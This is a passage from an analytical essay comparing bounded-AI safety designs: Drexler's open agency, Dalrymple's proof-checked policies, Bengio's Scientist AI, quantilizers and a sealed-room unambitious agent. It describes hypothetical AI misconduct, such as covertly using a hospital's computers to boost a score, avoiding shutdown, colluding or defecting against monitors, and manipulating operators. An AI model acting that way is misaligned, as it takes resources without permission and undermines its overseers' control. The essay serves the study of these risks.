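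Dalrymple now puts more weight on AI systems having good motives. In *Dialogue*, a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour from January 2026, he argued that the most efficient way for AI to gain strategic ability involves learning and refining almost all human concepts. He thinks this makes alignment much easier than he had believed. In the interview, he expected both rogue and aligned AI, and said the aligned systems would use verification tools to prove things to one another and defend against the rest. He argued that if twenty systems work together and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting on a given day, a majority will never defect at once. That follows if they fail independently, but copies of one model could all fail for the same reason. Asked about this, he said giving them different standing instructions would probably provide enough diversity.

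He admits that published evidence persuades him less than his own impressions from questioning each new model. Those impressions are weak grounds for trusting AI motives, and the 2022 design was meant to make such trust unnecessary. But his political argument, that a containment method protects nobody from developers who decline to use it, doesn't depend on those impressions.

### A planner with nothing to plan for

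Bengio starts from the distinction between understanding the world and trying to change it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two components. One generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system is meant to help researchers, check the actions of riskier AI agents, and assist in building more capable AI safely. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into the means to affect the world, goal-directedness and intelligence. It proposes restricting the first two while making the system as intelligent as possible.

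The central part is the Predictor, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero, the organisation Bengio set up to build the system, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI* in which the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets a probability of 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for which words come next, so it learns to imitate people, including their drives and deceptions.

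To avoid this, the developers would first label the training data. They would label measurements, proofs and the results of running code as facts, and almost everything else as a record of what someone said. If a company writes that its fibrosis drug is safe, the data records only that the company wrote this. The drug's safety is treated as unobserved, and the Predictor estimates it from all the evidence. Likewise, a story in which a machine begs not to be switched off is evidence about its writer, and the Predictor gets no reward for continuing the story.

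The training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that developers never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who could make his World Cup prediction come true by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A Predictor scored on later events could have a similar incentive to steer them. The Scientist AI therefore trains only on a fixed set of past data. It can still predict the effects of its own answers if someone asks, but its training doesn't reward it for bringing them about.

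This requirement conflicts with part of Drexler's case. He expects AI components to stay docile because developers keep the ones that perform well in use. Bengio would forbid choosing between Predictors on that basis, since doing so rewards them for their effects on the world. Under his rule, commercial developers would have to give up an ordinary way of improving a product.

A Predictor doesn't write plans by itself, so ordinary code, which people can audit, queries it and determines how its answers are used. The board of the fibrosis programme could submit each planner's proposal and ask for the probability that at least one volunteer would suffer serious liver damage. The same code uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it compares the Predictor's estimates of how likely harm would be with and without the answer, and returns "no prediction" if the difference is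 too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that revealing this would lead to harm. If the risk would otherwise be 1% (an invented figure), the answer raises the odds of harm about 42-fold, and the code withholds it.

### What the safety proof covers

The main result since 2025 is theoretical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider the possibility that training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, even though nothing rewards it for being dangerous. They prove that, under certain conditions,

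P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

To define R, they sort all the Predictors that training could start from into groups, according to how well each fits the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000 (again invented figures), the probability would be at most one in a million.

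Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider need many coordinated errors. The Predictor would have to underestimate danger across many questions, in a way that let a harmful plan proceed. They expect C to be small because training contains no direct signal that favours such a pattern. Most disagreement will probably be about these two numbers, since the inequality itself is simple. An internal process that happened to make predictions more accurate might also pursue a goal, and training could then favour it without anyone intending to. Bengio and colleagues answer that the process would still have to produce the coordinated errors, which should worsen its score. They don't have a trained Scientist AI to test this on.

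The proof also has a narrow scope. It measures danger by the best prediction that the available data supports, so even a perfect Predictor could miss a hazard that is absent from the data. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that use the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether the result still holds when several Predictors interact, as they would in an open agency. They specify what the labelling of data must achieve but do not yet provide an algorithm for it.

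*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the broader objection that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent. Another problem is that people want agents, as Rob Wiblin noted when introducing a 2026 interview with Bengio. He added that critics expect the system to arrive too late to matter. Bengio now believes that the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees, but the 2026 proof does not cover this. LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and was still building the system in November 2026.

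### What each version has to get right

| Version | What has to be right | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Open agency | Critics and monitors are independent enough to expose a bad plan, and people choose well | Several systems miss or hide the same danger |
| Task-directed AGI | Every internal process has a stopping point, and the AI understands the task as the user meant it | One process keeps seeking resources after the task is done |
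| Open Agency Architecture | The model includes the relevant hazards, the specification rules out the relevant harms, and proofs are feasible | A policy with a valid proof does harm that the model or specification omits |
| Scientist AI | Training never rewards consequences, the data labels separate facts from claims, and dangerous Predictors are as rare as the theory assumes | The Predictor consistently underestimates harm, or the code around it acts as an unsafe agent |

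These designs differ most in how they would deal with a hidden motive. Suppose the system proposing fibrosis compounds has acquired the goal of gaining more computing power and designs its experiments to need a lot of it. In an open agency, a critic would have to notice that the experiments are wasteful. Yudkowsky's requirement would rule out the goal, if engineers could verify that the system met it. Dalrymple's checker would reject the plan if the specification limited computing, without anyone having to discover the motive. Bengio's Predictor could estimate how much computing the plan would use and whether a cheaper one would work as well, but only if people or the surrounding code asked.

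Ignorance is harder to guard against than bad motives. If the compound becomes poisonous when taken with a common antibiotic, and no data points to this, a perfectly bounded AI could still recommend it. The compound could also pass a proof-based check that relies on current science, and an honest Predictor could give it a low probability of harm. The fibrosis programme's best protection would be its trial in 60 volunteers, with a doctor who can stop it. The stricter designs therefore still need some of Drexler's organisation around them. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes such a combination, in which a Scientist AI predicts the risks of an action, such as installing a software patch, while separate systems verify the result and control what happens next.

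## The case that bounded parts are either unsafe or uncompetitive

A design that relies on limited parts for safety needs parts that are weak enough to control and strong enough to be worth using. Two critics of Drexler doubt that a part can be both. Nate Soares puts the doubt more starkly in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, a 2022 post in which he answers an imaginary Drexler and warns that he may be misrepresenting the real one. Soares expects that if engineers split AI into separate services, either the services will lack what makes intelligence powerful and be too weak to matter, or one of them will have so much general intelligence that it contains the whole alignment problem. He worries most about a stage when a system's abilities spread quickly to new subjects and the good behaviour it learned in training does not spread with them.

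The AI researcher Richard Ngo had already made a milder version of this argument in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a response to Drexler's model of AI as a collection of services. He thinks that more powerful services are harder to make safe, and that less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. This trade-off may still allow services that are acceptably safe and can be combined into a competitive system.

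Let S be the highest capability at which people can still make a part safe, and M the lowest capability at which parts, working together, can compete with a unified agent. If S is below M, the critics are right, because any part capable enough to compete is too capable for people to make safe. If S is above M, designers can use parts whose capability falls between the two. This simplifies a good deal, since capability isn't a single number and a part's safety depends on what surrounds it, but it covers most of the critics' arguments, which are that S is low or that M is high.

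### Plans that have to contain a reasoner

External planning may not avoid the dilemma, even if the very capable planner only writes plans for people to read and weaker systems to carry out. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a blogger's fictionalised account of a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, considers a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth claims that instrumental convergence appears in the list itself, because most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them. A search for plans that work will therefore mostly find harmful ones, even if the program searching never acts. People would have to recognise and reject those plans, and might have to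 read a great many before they reached a good one.

Soares added, in a comment on that conversation, that a plan for a large and chaotic world can't be complete. Suppose the fibrosis programme needs twenty experiments in a row, and each has ten possible results that matter (the numbers are invented). A plan that settles every response in advance has to cover 10^20 sequences of results, which would take a person about three trillion years to check at one per second. A scientist in the laboratory has to interpret only the twenty results that occur. Soares describes a reasoner, a system that thinks as events unfold, as a way of compressing a plan.

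More memory wouldn't solve the problem. The right response to a surprising experiment is often to rethink the concepts that led to it, and a planner working in advance would have to do this for thousands of results that never happen. In the late 1980s, some AI planning researchers proposed storing a response to every situation and met a similar difficulty. One fix was to have the stored plan sometimes call a planner to decide what to do next.

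Soares goes through what an oracle could return if people asked it for such a plan:

| What the oracle returns | What people can do with it | What they still have to make safe |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Nothing | Nothing, but the oracle is useless |
| A report that it ran out of memory or time | Nothing | Nothing, but the oracle is useless |
| A plan that includes running a reasoner | Run the reasoner | The reasoner |
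| A request for live observations, with one action in reply to each | Carry out actions they mostly can't interpret | The oracle, which now steers events |

Soares thinks that calling the AI an "oracle" reassures people without protecting them in both of the useful cases. *Tools want to become agents* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. A good plan makes efficient use of its owner's resources, which include the AI. If a foundation asked for the cheapest way to develop a fibrosis drug, the AI might recommend, without any deception, that the foundation put it in charge.

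Soares doubts that the oracle could even design a reasoner that people can trust. It would have to describe a mind with readable parts and clearly identifiable goals, and he expects AI to be capable of dangerous things well before it can design one. A commenter suggested that alignment might be only slightly too hard for a small group of people, in which case a messy, moderately capable AI could solve it before any AI was able to seize power. The commenter believed this less after writing it down.

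Other commenters tested the argument on chess by asking whether a superhuman AI could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players in history. One assumed the beginner could memorise 1,000 moves. Even if each move in a forty-move line had a 98% chance of being played as predicted, the whole line would be played only about 45% of the time (0.98^40), and Carlsen could deliberately play an unusual move to leave it. Another commenter thought a very good book would teach concepts instead of lines, perhaps a hundred new ones as useful as "pressure" or "development". That book might work, but it would rely on the reader thinking during the game.

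The chess book also suggests that the dilemma is flawed, because a plan may need a reasoner without needing a single AI with a long-run goal. The fibrosis programme's plan is incomplete on purpose, and when the rats' livers fail, the board asks several planners for new options. Soares sees this as similar to the last row of his table, while Drexler sees it as how an open agency is supposed to work. The two arrangements differ in how often somebody has to ask for a new plan and whether people can understand the answer. A board can consider a new plan every few months, but if the work needs a new decision every minute, the board will approve decisions without reading them.

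Soares's argument was mainly about a "pivotal act", a feat large enough to end the danger from AI as a whole. He thought it plausible that researchers could cure cancer through an enormous amount of fast trial and error, without relying on a reasoner, but he knew of no pivotal act that looked as easy.

### Wanting, in the behaviourist sense

A reasoner that adapts might still be harmless if it had no aims of its own. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that systems able to complete long projects tend to have aims. People often remarked that the AI of that year was poor at large engineering projects and that it didn't seem to want much, and he regards these as more or less the same fact.

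His definition is about behaviour and makes no claim about feelings. An AI system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long projects require the same persistence, because a system that changed its target after every setback would seldom finish anything.

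Soares adds, with even less argument by his own account, that the target need not be the one developers intended. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but people acquired a taste for good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, and later invented birth control. An AI system could likewise end up persistently pursuing some by-product of its training. An attempt to shut it down would then be another obstacle, and the system would excel at getting round obstacles. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, more recently repeats that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

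Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied that Soares had used "want" in two senses. If people ask a language model how to achieve X, it will suggest ways round each obstacle, and with the right tools it will often achieve X. By Soares's definition, the model wants X. But if people change the prompt, it will work just as well towards Y. The usual arguments for danger apply to systems whose aims people can't change or test, and a system's ability to finish long projects doesn't show that its aims are like that. This logic seems right to me, but it doesn't settle whether such systems are dangerous.

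Christiano expects more capable systems to be more likely to want things. He attributes this to training, in which a system that earns high reward in many settings may come to want reward or something that usually accompanies it.

Another commenter argued that even if a model has no lasting aim, a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step towards X does have one, and the combination can be as persistent as any agent. That is true, but people can find and edit the aim in such a system. In the fibrosis programme, the persistent aim is in the board's instructions, which the board can withdraw.

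Another reply described how to train an AI for long projects without rewarding it for distant results. On a six-month project, for example, a person would rate each hour of the AI's actions by how useful they looked for the final objective. The AI would then have more reason to satisfy the reviewer than to influence events six months away. However, reviewers would underrate good work they didn't understand, and the commenter was unsure whether this would reduce performance a little or a lot.

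In a later review of the post, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that investors complain about the same lack of persistence that reassures people worried about safety, so progress for one group is bad news for the other. He also listed possible solutions that Soares had not addressed. A system might want to finish a project but want even more to act with integrity. It might be persistent without resorting to treachery. Or people might decline to build such systems and stay in the loop despite commercial pressure.

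AI agents now finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so Soares's claim is easier to test than it was in 2023. A test has to check whether agents keep pursuing an aim after they get a new prompt, because both sides expect agents to pursue an aim throughout a single task.

### How hard a task has to be

Ngo found a weakness in the argument about plans for curing cancer. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument can be worded the same way for each task, yet chess programs search through moves and evaluate the consequences without trying to acquire anything. Ngo was willing to concede that the argument holds for taking over the galaxy, but he wanted to know why curing cancer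 should be more like that than like playing chess.

One commenter answered that danger depends on how difficult a task is and how much it involves the outside world. The commenter argued that a company selling a real product against competitors needs an AI that can outwit people, and that such an AI would need little more ability to outwit its owners. Ngo accepted most of this but asked why AI should become dangerous at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Evolution shaped people strongly for pursuing goals and hardly at all for abstract science, so he thought AI might overtake them at science while remaining much less inclined to pursue goals than people are. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* also notes that AI had met several "grand challenges" with far less generality than people expected them to need.

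Success in mathematics would do little to settle their disagreement, because the commenter who argued with Ngo also thought a safe system could probably handle the Riemann hypothesis. Pure mathematics barely involves the outside world. A drug programme would be a better test because it involves laboratories, money and patients.

### Moving the source of large effects

Another suspicion is that the safety argument for a divided design works only because nobody looks at the whole system at once. *Shell games* (tsvibt, 2022) compares some proposals to a medieval perpetual-motion wheel. The inventor can explain how each weight rises and how each bar turns the wheel. When a critic asks where the energy for one movement comes from, the inventor points to another part, and when asked about that part, points to yet another.

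The equivalent in AI is a scheme in which every component is too weak to change the world but the whole is supposed to transform it. tsvibt concedes that such a scheme can be sound, since a brain is intelligent and no neuron is. But weak parts don't guarantee a safe whole. One part, or several together, must still work out how to produce large effects, and the system's designers have to understand what determines the direction of those effects.

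New understanding raises the same difficulty. Suppose a bounded system in the fibrosis programme discovers a mechanism of scarring that no biologist knew. If it learned this while working, its designers have to explain why learning something so new left its aims unchanged. If it learned this in training, they have to explain how training produced knowledge about a situation that the training never included. Drexler's specialists, each restarted from the same saved state, would be easier to predict, but someone would still have to explain where their discoveries come from.

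A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 draft raised Soares's dilemma, and both Dalrymple and Drexler replied. Drexler said that the objection rested on a confusion between two of his arguments. His case against collusion doesn't require the systems to have limited intelligence. He claims that collusion is fragile even among superintelligent systems, under conditions that people can naturally arrange.

This answers the objection that the parts must be too weak to matter. It also changes what S means, because a planner that would be dangerous alone may be acceptable if it can't act and independent critics examine its work. But Drexler has then accepted very strong parts, and safety depends on the arrangement around them. Soares has a further objection, which no arrangement can answer by itself. He expects systems without such divisions to gain abilities faster, and to end the world before people using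 divided systems can save it.

Dalrymple agreed that one silo in his design, the one that searches for a policy, would contain a great deal of general intelligence. Formal specifications and a model checker are meant to direct that search toward the right objective. He also accepted that his design avoids the central problem, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. He said that something more ambitious would be necessary in the long run, and described his design as a compromise made because time was short and theory had not advanced enough.

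A commenter replied that the central problem is the less grand one of building a system that can gain whatever new understanding an impressive task requires without killing its makers. On that view, the danger begins earlier, while AI is drafting the scientific model. Dalrymple expected AI mostly to consolidate known science at that stage and to apply superhuman ingenuity in engineering. That is believable for a mask factory, but a fibrosis drug may depend on biology that nobody knows yet.

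### Why weak parts might not combine well

If engineers keep each part weak enough to trust, the parts have to work together to make up for that weakness. Ngo gives writing his own critique of Drexler as an example of a job that is hard to split up this way. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, and he revised it as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide that understanding among several services, or how one service that understood Drexler would pass that understanding to another that wrote essays.

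He objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and what passes between them, not to modules themselves. By 2019, networks that learned a whole task at once already outperformed systems assembled from hand-designed stages. In the fibrosis programme, one system passes the next a list of twenty compounds with test results. If engineers trained the two systems together, they might exchange thousands of numbers that captured far more about each molecule, but no board member could read them. Drexler's argument depends on each service having a known task. Otherwise, as Ngo remarks, each lobe of the brain would count as a service, and a collection of services could be as dangerous as any agent.

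People also use the same faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar abilities, it may be cheaper to build one system that has them all and picks up new tasks quickly. General-purpose language models fit this argument better than they fit the separate specialists described in Drexler's 2019 report. But Ngo went on to infer that the result would be the kind of system people usually worry about. That inference is weaker now because Drexler's later design lets copies of one model fill every role with different instructions, so the roles can share knowledge without sharing a goal.

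The orchestrator is probably the hardest part to keep bounded. Training can score a translation system on each translation, so an episode (the stretch of activity that training evaluates) ends when the translation is done. An orchestrator for the fibrosis programme would have to choose services, allocate money and follow a plan for four years. Ngo thinks it would need wide knowledge of the world and arbitrarily long episodes, and that if it acquired a goal, it could use every other service to pursue it. He guesses that Drexler would build the orchestrator itself from bounded services. If so, their disagreement is about how well such an orchestrator would compete.

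Under competition, a firm also has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it. Ngo expects the narrow systems to merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and told Ngo he considers it more relevant than other threats.

Ngo conceded that services would plausibly replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He also thought a superintelligence made of services was much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified one. But he worried that unified agents would eventually arrive and overtake the service-based system, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would try harder to improve themselves. He didn't trust global coordination to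 stop people from building them.

### Gwern on tools and agents

A "tool", in Karnofsky's sense, makes a calculation, and a person takes any action. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete such tools because agents are more useful and also become more intelligent.

The argument from usefulness relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. Suppose AI does nine days of work and a person then takes one day to review it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 days, and the review takes more than half of that. However fast the AI gets, the job can't take less than a day. In general, if people take up a share h of the original time, speeding up everything else makes the whole process at most 1/h times faster. Gwern's example is a trading program in which a human overseer causes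 half the delay. Speeding up the rest can make the program at most twice as fast, and that limit would ruin it in that business.

Human involvement may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later they chose among the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Users also want tasks done for them. A driver uses Google Maps to get somewhere, and would mostly be happy to skip the driving.

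How much this matters depends on h. If the fibrosis board takes a week over each of its five handovers, it adds about five weeks to a programme of nearly four years, or 2.4% of the total time. Removing the board would save very little, because the work with mice and volunteers takes most of the time. If better methods made all the other work ten times faster, the board's share of the total time would rise to about a fifth. The pressure Gwern describes is weak in slow physical work and strong in trading, software and cyber defence, and it grows wherever AI removes the other delays.

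The argument from intelligence is that the ability to act helps a system learn. A medical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. A study comparing several treatments can assign more patients where the answer is still uncertain, which can improve on an even split by 50% or more. A learning system that chooses its own data, experiments and computing time should have similar advantages over one that takes whatever people give it.

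Gwern adds a proof, which the essay calls trivial, that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, so agents can do everything tools can. Gwern attaches conditions, such as the agent having enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and the proof doesn't show how large the advantage is. The same reasoning shows that any limited design is at best equal to the best unlimited one. Drexler can accept this as long as the difference is small enough to tolerate.

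The essay also uses "agency" broadly, both for a network choosing which part of a picture to examine closely and for a program trading shares. Choosing where to look needs no goal in the outside world. A bounded task can also include actions. The system looking for fibrosis compounds chooses each test after seeing the last result, with a budget of $3 million and a limit of eight months. So Gwern has a strong case against an AI that is only allowed to answer questions, but a weaker one against Drexler, whose systems are allowed to act within limits.

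A critic of the essay replied that most of an AI system's intelligence comes from learning to predict a large fixed body of data, and that agents can be comparatively simple programs built around such a model. The critic was writing about GPT-3.5. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so it is less clear how much of a system's ability comes from prediction and how much from practice at acting.

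### Premises left for evidence

The dilemma holds only if powerful parts are dangerous and weaker ones compete badly. Otherwise, people can use either weaker parts that do the job almost as well or powerful parts that they can make safe.

The argument that S is low depends mainly on the claim that competence at long tasks brings aims that outlast the task and survive a change of instructions. Christiano's reply shows that this doesn't follow from the definition of wanting. Experiments with trained systems might establish it, particularly if they gave the same system a series of long tasks with conflicting objectives. Drexler's answer also raises the question of whether oversight would work, because strong parts are acceptable in his design only if critics stay independent and people can tell a good plan from a persuasive one.

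Whether M is high depends on how much performance a system loses when people insist on readable interfaces, separate roles and pauses for approval. Engineers can measure this by giving a divided system and a unified one the same job and budget. The result may well differ between a drug programme and a trading desk. The orchestrator matters to both premises, since one built from short tasks might fail at long projects, while one trained on four-year results might be the kind of agent the design was meant to avoid.

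## Does a time and budget limit remove the reason to seek power?

Drexler expects a system with a bounded task to use as few resources as it can, which would leave it no reason to gather more. But that conclusion depends on which resources count against the system. An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty.

Suppose that the system looking for fibrosis compounds picks whichever plan has the highest value of

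Score = P(success) − 0.001 × metered spending,

where metered spending is everything that appears in the foundation's accounts. The honest plan pays for all the computing it uses. Another plan adds calculations on a nearby hospital's idle computers, without permission, and spends a little extra to connect to them. A third uses the hospital's computers to replace most of the computing that the foundation would have paid for.

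| Plan | Metered spending | P(success) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for everything | 60 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Add the hospital's computers | 65 | 0.99 | 0.925 |
| Replace paid computing with the hospital's | 20 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Adding the hospital's computers raises the score by 0.035. The limit therefore deters that plan only if the penalty for taking resources without recording them is above 0.035. If anyone notices just one time in ten, the penalty has to be above 0.35.

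So Drexler's claim holds for the resources that the score counts. He suggests charging a system far more for computing than it really costs, which would partly work here. The plan that adds the hospital's computers buys five more units than the honest plan, so it scores lower at any price above 0.008 per unit, eight times the original. But a higher price makes the replacement plan more attractive. Its lead over the honest plan grows from 0.04 at the original price to 0.32 at 0.008. Without any charge for spending, the system would have no reason to prefer the replacement plan to the honest one, since both succeed 95% of the time.

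Selection during development has the same gap. Developers who keep the version that is cheapest to run and performs well will drop one that wastes computing on securing its own future. But if they judge cost only by their own bills, they will also keep a version that has learned to use other people's machines, because their bills don't include that computing.

The example partly supports Drexler. The score can't exceed 1 and the honest plan already earns 0.89, so more power could add at most 0.11. A penalty above 0.11 for each unauthorised action would deter them all, if people could enforce it. With an open-ended goal, the possible gain has no such limit, and a large enough gain would outweigh any fixed penalty.

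### Knowing when to stop

Over-verification gives a system a use for resources even after it has finished its task. Mickey's broom, for example, kept working to become more certain that the cauldron was full. A penalty for each bucket would have stopped the broom, and a penalty for each check would stop the compound-finder soon after it completed its list.

If the checks run on the hospital's computers, they cost nothing, so every check is worth making. The system then keeps checking until its deadline, which limits how long it over-verifies but doesn't remove its reason to do so. If it finished the task two months early, more machines, or a way to keep people from altering the list, would raise its score in the remaining time.

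A satisficer, which accepts any plan that scores well enough, doesn't need the extra certainty. But its rule doesn't distinguish between plans that pass, so with a threshold of 0.88 it might choose any of the three in the table. If people raise the threshold to 0.90 to get slightly better work, they rule out the honest plan, which is the only acceptable one, and leave only the two that use the hospital's computers.

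Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the later name of the Singularity Institute), proposed a rule that falls between maximising and imitation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with an AI that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a source of ordinary plans, such as those that experienced chemists would propose. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the best fraction q. If B(a) is the probability that the chemists would propose plan a, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

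Q(a) = B(a) / q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the chemists. The same factor limits expected harm. For any measure of harm c that is never negative, even one that nobody has written down,

E[c | quantilizer] ≤ E[c | chemists] / q.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer does roughly as well as someone who asks for a hundred plans and uses the best. If one chemist in 100,000 would propose borrowing the hospital's computers, the quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000 tasks, while a maximiser would do it every time.

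That limits what a badly chosen score can do, without requiring us to measure every resource. But the protection weakens with repetition. If the risk is one in a thousand on each task, there is a 63% chance that the quantilizer picks such a plan at least once over 1,000 independent tasks. The protection also depends on the chemists. The quantilizer can hardly ever choose a plan that no chemist would think of, and if some rare human plans would be catastrophic, making them a hundred times more likely isn't worth it. The quantilizer still ranks plans by the same score, so taking resources remains an advantage, but there is a limit to how strongly that advantage affects the choice.

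### Which goals and horizons the theorems cover

In the best-known mathematical argument about power-seeking, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what an ideal agent would do under most possible goals, without assuming a particular task. The agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future matters, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one received now.

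They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the reward that an optimal agent could expect from a state, averaged over many reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total discounted reward that the best policy would collect, and subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the starting state. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down averages 1/2, because it is stuck in one state. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one averages 2/3, so having more options gives it more power.

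The argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown rests on counting the possible ways to assign rewards. Suppose an agent could spend the rest of time in one of three states, one of which is being shut down, and their rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments. In the other four, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future avoids shutdown. With 1,000 possible final states, shutdown would be best in one in every 1,000 assignments. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of others, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

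How much of this applies to a bounded task depends on the discount rate, γ. The general result about keeping options open holds for every γ, but only in environments where one set of futures contains a relabelled copy of the other, a symmetry that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. Their result about shutdown applies to many more environments, but only to agents that maximise average reward forever. They only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others. At γ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead, and if rewards are independent and random, it is as likely to walk into the room with fewer options as into the one with more.

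This supports Drexler's view that the horizon matters, but it doesn't show that his bounded tasks remove the reason to seek power. A system that makes one decision a day for eight months looks about 240 steps ahead, which is far from γ = 0. The theorem about shutdown doesn't directly apply to it either, because its future is finite.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that counting goals reveals much about any real agent, because an agent acts on the reward function it has, not on rearrangements of it. Using the count to predict behavior requires showing that developers could easily have ended up with one of the rearrangements instead. Turner and colleagues concede part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

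Thorstad also replaces the example's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the environment, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. That may be right, in which case developers have an easy way to retire an AI. Or a sensible agent might regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

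Even an agent that avoids shutdown doesn't necessarily want to disempower anybody. Thorstad compares this with money, which is useful for almost everything a person wants. Few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and fairness. The objection applies to arguments both for and against bounded tasks. A goal such as "deliver the list by Friday, then stop" is rare among possible goals, but that doesn't make it hard to choose. Counting possible goals also can't show whether training can reliably produce this one.

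### A deadline inside a sealed room

A time limit completely removes the reason to seek power if nothing the agent gains outside can benefit it before time runs out. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent designed around this condition. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text to a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode and sets every remaining reward to zero. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.

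The agent could perhaps persuade the operator to acquire a fortune on its behalf. But the operator can't do this without opening the door to the room, and by then the agent has all the reward it will ever get for that episode. Power outside the room is therefore useless to the agent, however intelligent it is.

The agent also has to believe this, which turns out to be the hard part. It learns a model of the world from experience, and two models might fit its experience equally well. In one, its reward is the number that the operator enters. In the other, it is whatever number the computer's memory ends up containing, which someone outside could change later. An agent with the second model would have a reason to manipulate the operator after all. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models that need little memory during an episode. A model that keeps track of the outside world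 while the door is shut should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen, so the agent should come to reject it. They prove that

P(from some episode onwards, the agent always uses a benign model) → 1

as the penalty for memory becomes more severe. A model is benign if the agent's rewards in an episode don't depend on anything it causes outside during that episode.

The proof assumes that no information leaves the room, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the agent's initial models include the true description of the world. It also assumes that dangerous models that predict well need more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this from game-playing programs, but no proof. The result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in any particular episode. Nobody could run the agent, because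 it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. In the limit, it earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over some episodes to show it what to do, though its designers expect it to do far better. They also acknowledge that it would learn to give answers that seem correct to the operator but may not be.

The sealed room cuts a system off from outside events, which an ordinary deadline does not do. A planner for the fibrosis programme could work in such a room, since it only has to read data and print proposals, but the system that orders laboratory tests for eight months could not. Its score depends on events outside, and money it acquired in the first month would still be useful in the second. Drexler's argument that power brings its benefits too late is therefore sound for translating a sentence but much weaker for a task that takes most of a year.

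### Rewarding one step at a time

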